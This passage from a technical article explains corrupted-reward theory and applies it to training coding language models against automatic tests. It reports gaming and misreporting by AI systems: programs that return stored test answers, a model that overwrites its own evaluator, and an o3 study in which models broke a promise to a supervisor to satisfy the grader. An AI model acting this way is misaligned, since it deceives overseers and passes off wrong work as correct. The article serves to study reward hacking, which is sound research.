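| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 11 (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | start (6) |

The distance between two cells is the number of moves between them. The top right corner shows 11 and the cell below it shows 6. They are one move apart but differ by 5, so they clash by 4. Repeating this for every pair of cells gives, for example:

| Cell | Number of clashes | Total size of clashes |
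|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 8 | 17 |
| Bottom left corner | 8 | 17 |
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Cell below the top right corner | 1 | 4 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm marks both corners. If its list is ordered by number of clashes, the starting cell comes next. That cell clashed only with the corners, so it has no clashes left and the algorithm stops.

The agent still needs a reward for the marked cells. Mancuso and colleagues use the lowest value that smoothness allows, which is the largest value of Ṙ(y) − d(x, y) over all uncorrupted cells y. For the top right corner this is 6, since the goal is worth 10 and is four moves away. The highest value that smoothness allows is 7. (They suggest that an agent with access to a supervisor could use such ranges to decide which state to ask about, but they did not test this.)

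An agent that maximises these cautious rewards finds a truly optimal policy if at least one optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. The cautious reward is correct in uncorrupted states and never too high in corrupt ones, so the optimal policy that avoids corrupt states keeps its full value and no other policy is overvalued. Any policy that maximises the cautious reward must therefore be truly optimal.

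Mancuso and colleagues tested the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also used a second grid, OnTheWay, which has two more false readings of 11 near the goal. The rewards per episode were the same in both grids:

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes to learn Corners | Episodes to learn OnTheWay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the readings | 73 | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
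| PPO with the true rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| PPO with the readings and the detection algorithm | 64 | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |

These totals fit episodes of eight moves. The uncorrected agent crosses three cells worth 6 each, then spends five steps in a corner where the observed reward is 11 and the true reward is 6. Its observed reward is therefore 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73, and its true reward is 8 × 6 = 48. The best route to the goal earns 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 10 = 64. The agent with the detection algorithm reached the same total, but needed about twice as many episodes as the agent that saw the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues caution that such episode counts are noisy.

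In OnTheWay, every optimal route passes through one of the false cells near the goal, so the guarantee does not apply. The best route that avoids these cells earns 61. The agent still reached 64, because the lowest value that smoothness allows for the false cells, 8, is also their true value. The paper's diagram gives their true reward as 6, but this is probably a misprint for 8. A reward of 6 would break the smoothness condition, since a neighbouring cell is worth 9, and would keep every route below 64 points.

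Assuming smoothness alone does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorem. Reversing all true rewards leaves the size of every difference unchanged, so the reverse of a smooth reward is equally smooth. In Corners, with possible rewards from 6 to 11, reversal replaces r with 17 − r. The goal is then worth 7 and the two false corners are worth 11. The reversed environment is smooth and has two correct readings, at those corners, so it meets the first two conditions.

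The reversed environment fails the third condition. In it, the 23 cells other than the corners are corrupt, and each can clash with at most two correct cells, while each corner clashes with eight cells. The assumption that the states which clash most are the corrupt ones therefore rules this environment out.

There is one exception. Suppose the kitchen, hall and study all show 0.5 and are close together, and the shower shows 1 and is 0.3 from each of them. The algorithm correctly marks the shower as corrupt, but its true reward may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The two extremes are reversed versions of each other, and both meet all three conditions. The robot can do no better than divide its time equally between the shower and the other rooms, with a worst-case loss of 0.15 per step. The extra assumption that some optimal policy avoids corrupt states solves this by ruling out a shower worth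 more than 0.5.

The method also depends on the designer's choice of distance. If every distance in Corners were five times as large, no readings would conflict, so the algorithm would find no faults. If every distance were halved, even the true rewards would violate the smoothness condition.

For some tasks, no reasonable distance works. Egashira and colleagues trained their models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answer, 79.637, earns a reward of 1 and 79.636 earns 0, so a correct reward has a spike at the right answer. A detection algorithm that used the numerical distance between answers might mistake that spike for corruption. When they altered the checker to also accept answers that were close, the observed reward became smoother but less accurate. After about 50 training steps, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving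 well below the accuracy of models trained with an intact checker.

Training in small batches requires a stronger version of the third condition, because the algorithm must find the corrupt states in each run separately. If a run visits only one correct and one corrupt state, the two clash with each other equally, and the readings don't show which one is wrong.

### Faults that come and go

Much of the research on corrupted rewards deals with errors that vary from one visit to the next, unlike the fixed errors of a CRMDP. Typically, an adversary may alter the rewards but has a limited *corruption budget*. If c_t measures how much the adversary changes the environment in episode t, the budget C caps the total c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T over T episodes.

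For agents that must also learn the transitions, *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) proved a regret bound that grows roughly like C√T + C², leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to

√T + C

For a million episodes and a budget of 5,000, the older formula gives 30 million, which is more than the agent could lose. The newer one gives 6,000, or 0.006 per episode.

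The algorithm does not require C as an input. It runs several learning algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and picks one at random for each episode. An algorithm designed for heavy corruption is safer but learns less efficiently, so committing to a single guess of C would be risky.

The term C is unavoidable because an adversary can make a bad room look good until the budget runs out. If C grows more slowly than T, regret per episode still goes to zero.

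A permanently corrupt state uses up budget in every episode. Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and define c_t by the largest change anywhere in the environment, whether or not the agent goes there. If the shower's true reward is 0 but its observed reward is always the maximum, c_t is 1 in every episode and C equals T. The bound then exceeds T, the most any agent could lose, so it is vacuous.

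In some newer work, the adversary sees the agent's choice before altering the reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a bandit problem of this kind, with a known corruption budget and regret measured in true rewards. This is closer to a faulty shower, because the adversary can wait until the robot goes there. But with a budget of 100, the adversary can make a worthless shower show 1 only a hundred times, so the robot can outlast it. A short-circuited sensor has no such limit.

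*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the form U + √(UC), plus a smaller term, where U grows only with the square of log T. For large C this looks better than √T + C, but the comparison depends on whether each result's regret counts true or altered rewards. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier bound of much the same form used a different definition of regret.

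Repeated visits are not always possible. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the agent receives one human label per run, and an adversary may flip up to C of them. The agent cannot ask about the same run again and take a majority vote, so any protection has to come from what different runs have in common.

Another approach limits the *probability* of corruption. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, an adversary replaces each reward sample with probability ε, which must be below one half. As described earlier, the median then recovers any noise-free true reward. With ε = 0.2, for example, the chance that most of 25 samples are replaced is about 1 in 2,700.

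If the true rewards are noisy, the algorithm uses half of the samples from a state and action to set an upper and a lower cut-off, and averages the samples from the other half that fall between them. The error of this estimate is at most on the order of

σ(√ε + √(log(8/δ)/M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of samples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. More samples reduce the second term but not the first.

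The paper proves that an error of order √ε is unavoidable, using two problems that look the same to the agent. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a room shows 1 on half of all visits and 0 on the rest. If the adversary always inserts a 1, the room's true average is 4/9. If the adversary always inserts a 0, it is 5/9. No number of visits can distinguish the two, so a small version of the no-free-lunch problem remains. If the robot could instead go to a room known to be worth 0.5, its unavoidable loss would be about 0.03 per step. (Here the gap is of order ε and not √ε, because the rewards cannot go outside the range from 0 to 1.)

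In the original algorithm's guarantee, the effect of corruption also grew if the agent rarely tried some action in some state. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, also by Maity and Mitra, removes this dependence when only rewards are corrupted. Its algorithm updates after each large batch of samples instead of after every sample, and its guarantee matches the known lower limit on the error that corruption causes.

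If the error rates are known, one can correct for them with a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) does this in general, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does it for agents that operate a computer.

All these results for random corruption need the error rate to be limited in *each* state. If a robot spends 1 per cent of its time in the shower and always receives false rewards there but nowhere else, its overall error rate is only 1 per cent. But its error rate in the shower is 100 per cent, so the guarantees do not apply. The same overall rate would be harmless if the errors were spread randomly across all rooms.

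An average over many tasks can hide such differences. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker that judges answers without a reference solution wrongly rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49 per cent to the hardest quarter. To rely on a guarantee for corrupted samples, a designer therefore has to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of state, including states that the agent seldom visits at first.

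## Judging a present-day training setup by the theorem

Developers often train language models to write code by running automatic tests on their code and rewarding the model if the tests pass. The developers want code that does what the user asked for, but tests check only part of that. This is therefore a corrupt reward problem, and the procedure for finding rival explanations works here as it did for the house robot.

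### A coding task as a CRMDP

A state is a task together with a submitted program. The observed reward is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The true reward is 1 if the program does what the user asked for and 0 if it does not. The agent, in the theorem's sense, is the model plus the algorithm that adjusts it. The algorithm receives the observed reward, but the model typically does not.

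Suppose the user wants a list of customer names in alphabetical order, and the tests contain only lower-case names. Here are five possible programs:

| Program | Observed reward | True reward, likely environment | True reward, reversed environment | True reward, another rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores capital letters when sorting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts all capitalised names first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
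| Returns stored answers to the test lists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores capitals, but its function has a name the tests don't expect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the reversed environment, the user wants a program that does not run, so common sense rules it out. The rival in the last column is harder to rule out, because the rest of the user's software may sort by character code, which puts capitals first. If neither the request nor the surrounding code shows which order the user wants, the agent's best option is to choose between the first two programs at random and risk a loss of 0.5. Theorem 11 therefore does not cover the setup as a whole, but its argument still applies to individual tasks. If a share s of all tasks is ambiguous in this way, the unavoidable loss is s/2 per task.

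The tests wrongly reject the fourth program, but this doesn't hurt a good agent, because the first program passes. The stored answers are a bigger problem, because the developers know they are worthless but an algorithm that uses only the test results treats them like a correct program. The developers have to bring what they know into training some other way. Most projects rely on some mix of human review, problems with known answers, a low share of faulty tests, and whatever the model learned about people's wishes before this training.

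### Reviewed episodes as safe states

When a person reads the program and sets the reward, the developers are treating that episode as a safe state. Treating it this way is justified if independent reviewers agree with each other and with the people who will use the code.

Reviewers often disagree or cannot decide whether a patch, a change meant to fix a program, is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 studies and audits of how to tell whether a patch is correct. In one study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118, or 62 per cent. In another, reviewers examined 77 patches that had passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. If a project forces a verdict in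 such cases, the reviewer becomes the source of the corruption in the reward.

Reviewers who know a project well can also be much stricter than its tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. That figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and newer models may do better.

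Even perfect reviews are of limited use if they reveal nothing about unreviewed episodes. One remedy is to choose episodes for review at random after the model has submitted its program. Suppose reviewers check a share p of submissions and replace the test result with their own verdict. A program with stored answers then earns an average reward of 1 − p. If honest attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, they earn 0.9 on average, so reviewers must check more than 10 per cent of submissions for honest attempts to earn more than cheating. On a hard task where honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, reviewers must check more than 80 per cent. Random review is therefore least effective on hard tasks, where cheating has the largest advantage, unless cheating also carries a penalty.

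If this assumption fails, the model may behave better when it predicts that someone will review the episode. Reviewers may also find that a growing share of the programs that pass the tests are wrong.

### Problems with known answers as calibration

Developers usually check that a task's reference solution passes the task's tests. This is weak calibration because tests that accept every program would also pass this check, just as a sensor stuck at 0.75 passed the baking test. A better check also runs the tests on programs known to be wrong and on correct programs written differently from the reference.

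*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests a checker before training starts by searching for wrong answers that it accepts. Its examples of realistic bugs include a checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer and one that treats printed text as proof that a program works. Simple search could reliably find answers that exploit such bugs.

Checks with alternative correct solutions reveal the opposite fault, where tests reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the audit of 138 hard coding problems mentioned earlier. In 35.5 per cent of them, the tests required particular implementation details. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description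 did not mention.

Known answers are also less useful once the model has memorised them. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem didn't specify. Solving a problem whose description omits necessary information is a clear sign of memorisation. A high score on familiar problems is then little evidence of whether the tests reward the right thing on new ones.

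### The share of faulty tests as a bound

A project that trusts its tests because few of them are wrong relies on a limit like Everitt and colleagues' q. Auditors have measured several related quantities. For example, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder tasks that the company had recommended.

| Grader | Sample | Result | Source |
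|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of SWE-bench Verified | 877 patches that passed | 68 (7.8%) failed the projects' full test suites | Wu and colleagues |
| Automatically generated tests | 229 and 176 patches that passed, from two models | 50 (22%) and 58 (33%) failed withheld tests | Wu and colleagues |
| Tests and descriptions of SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | 27% broken according to AI-assisted review, 34% according to engineers | OpenAI |
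| Rule-based maths checker | MATH-500 problems | Accepted no wrong answers, rejected 10.4% of correct ones | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 problems | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, rejected 16.2% of correct ones | Gupta and Joshi |

These percentages are not comparable, since some are shares of accepted work, some of tasks and some of wrong answers. Several are also uncertain. For SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the engineers looked only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

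The 877 patches come from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which estimates that 11 per cent of them are wrong. The paper takes the share of wrong patches among the 77 reviewed (22 of 77), applies it to all 260 patches that behaved suspiciously, and adds 23 wrong patches found in other ways. This counts the 51 undecided patches among the 77 as right. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31 per cent.

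No such bound stays valid throughout training, because the model's submissions change. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. A project that relies on a bound therefore has to keep measuring it on the current model's work. The warning sign is that the test reward rises while the score on stricter, withheld tests does not.

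*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment in which weak tests inflated the reward but did little damage. Its author trained a small coding model on 250 basic programming tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in one set of runs and about 105 extra tests per task in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Both sets of models still improved on new tasks, which were scored with the extra tests, and the models trained with the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead (90 per cent interval: −0.42 to 0.74).

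The original tests did reward bad code. Nearly half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the model to search for more. An audit before training scored how weak each task's tests were, and those scores predicted the amount of wrongly rewarded work on each task, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

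Larger models or longer training might give a different result. A single trick that works on every task can cause severe damage even with a small model, as in the experiment with the word "python". Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in which a language model was the judge and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

Random errors are a poor guide to such cases. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied random errors by flipping test results during training. When the same flips applied to a whole group of attempts, error rates of up to 15 per cent lowered performance by less than 2 points.

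### What the model learned before training

In pretraining, an earlier stage, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text and picks up what people usually mean by a request. That knowledge can settle questions the tests leave open, such as how to sort names.

A standard training method makes this influence explicit. It maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its pretrained version. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the probability of answer y to request x is proportional to

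π_base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

Here π_base is the pretrained model and r is the reward used in training. If two programs receive the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose the pretrained model writes a correct program 30 per cent of the time and a program containing stored answers 1 per cent of the time, and both kinds pass. After training, the ratio is still 30 to 1, so only about 3 per cent of passing programs contain stored answers.

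On a harder task, the pretrained model might write a correct program only 0.1 per cent of the time. Stored answers would then outnumber correct programs 10 to 1, and would make up 91 per cent of passing programs after training. Prior knowledge therefore protects a project mainly on tasks the model could already do.

The protection also weakens if the wrong program receives slightly more reward. If stored answers get a bonus of 0.1 in the first example, perhaps because they run faster, their share of passing programs rises from 3 to 8 per cent with λ = 0.1, and to 83 per cent with λ = 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows as its errors get larger and as λ gets smaller.

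Developers can support this assumption by sampling the pretrained model on the training tasks and checking that wrong programs that pass are rare compared with correct ones. If the share of wrong programs among those that pass then rises during training, the prior is no longer keeping them rare. However, the formula treats each task separately, while a real model may learn a behavior on hard tasks and repeat it on easy ones.

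### Models that side with the grader

Theorem 11 is about an agent that cannot find out the true reward, but a language model may know what its developers want and still follow the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing what models believed about their grader.

They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two are swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

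The models were an early and a late version of o3, saved during a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The figures show how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, and in harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence over other authorities grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

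Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For one style choice, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The method has weaknesses. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke their promise less often than the untreated model. In a trial on models trained to please a known authority, the method mostly identified the right authority, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The results come from o3 before safety training, so they do not show how often a released model would do this.

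Still, the results suggest a problem that better information would not solve. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would consider only the tests, and broke its promise. In the terms of Theorem 16, it acted like the RL agent, which maximises observed reward, even though it had the information a CR agent would need.

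The developers have a problem similar to the agent's. A model that follows their intentions and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The developers cannot tell the two models apart using training data from such cases, so the experiment had to create cases where the grader conflicted with their intentions.

### What people cite the theorem for

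Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the theorem in a long list of evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and states that Everitt and colleagues prove the general reward corruption problem unsolvable. Everitt and colleagues use almost the same words, but "general" here refers to a class that contains every true reward function and every corruption function.

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable part. Applying this argument to AI control through Theorem 11 would require showing that controlling an AI means coping with every possible corruption, including an environment where users want programs that do not run. The theorem does support the narrower claim that reward data cannot guarantee good behaviour without some assumption about the grader.

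Several 2026 papers argue from other premises that reward hacking is inevitable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation measures only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. It proves that the agent then neglects what the evaluation does not measure.

Suppose correctness and readability matter equally, tests measure only correctness, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. If the evaluation and the developers' true aims influence the agent equally, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into correctness instead of the optimal 50. This distortion is certain, but the result is only about 5 per cent worse than the best possible. Theorem 11, by contrast, guarantees a large loss in some environment but does not guarantee a loss in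 any particular environment.

Wang and Huang also assume that each extra tool adds many new dimensions of quality, and conclude that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. This requires distortion to increase with the share of unmeasured dimensions, which the proposition they cite does not prove. With 100 equally important dimensions and otherwise the same numbers, the loss is about 5 per cent if the evaluation measures half of them, but only 0.5 per cent if it measures one, because the agent then has little to shift its effort towards.

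In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use more specific premises to reach a stronger conclusion, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. They assume that the agent pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes, that the objective contains too little information about the true reward, and that the agent knows its environment very well. They also assume that competently pursuing an unrelated goal is far worse than acting without any knowledge.

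One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps running as before, and random changes would rarely pass review. Only a competent agent could do great harm. The bound in Theorem 11 doesn't depend on capability, but in this model capability creates the danger, and limiting it by the right amount gives good results.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking inevitable, based on a three-part hypothesis: a reward compresses complex human aims into a simple score, training pushes the model towards the score's blind spots, and models and graders adapt to each other. The first part resembles observational equivalence, since a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. But the formula with λ shows that equal scores alone do not favour the fabrication.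 The argument also needs the second part's claim that blind spots are easier to reach than good answers.

### Where the model fits badly

A language model writes programs in tokens, which are word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token program is one of about 10^470 possible sequences. Theorem 11 still applies, because it holds for any finite number of states, but the positive results often rely on visiting every state, which is impossible here. The probability that the trained model submits a program that the tests misjudge matters more than the number of corrupt states, because a weak set of tests may accept countless wrong programs that the model never writes, or just one that it writes every time.

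A language model also generalises, so rewarding it for one program changes what it writes for other tasks. A few reviewed examples may therefore improve its behaviour on thousands of tasks, but faults can spread in the same way. The models that had learned to cheat on tests also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences in code style. A CRMDP can include assumptions about which states have similar rewards, but it does not describe how a neural network will extend behaviour learned on one task to others.

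Finally, a coding model may be able to change its own grader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training it did so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the tasks. A fixed corruption function can still describe this if the state includes the evaluator's files, as with the robot's rewired sensor. But every program then appears with every altered evaluator, so no small bound on the number of corrupt states is plausible. Storing the evaluator where the model cannot write to it removes all of those states.

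Developers also change the corruption whenever they repair a test, and a repair can introduce new errors. Wu and colleagues describe a team that strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The team found on inspection that its new tests for 53 of the tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution, and it had to revise or remove them.
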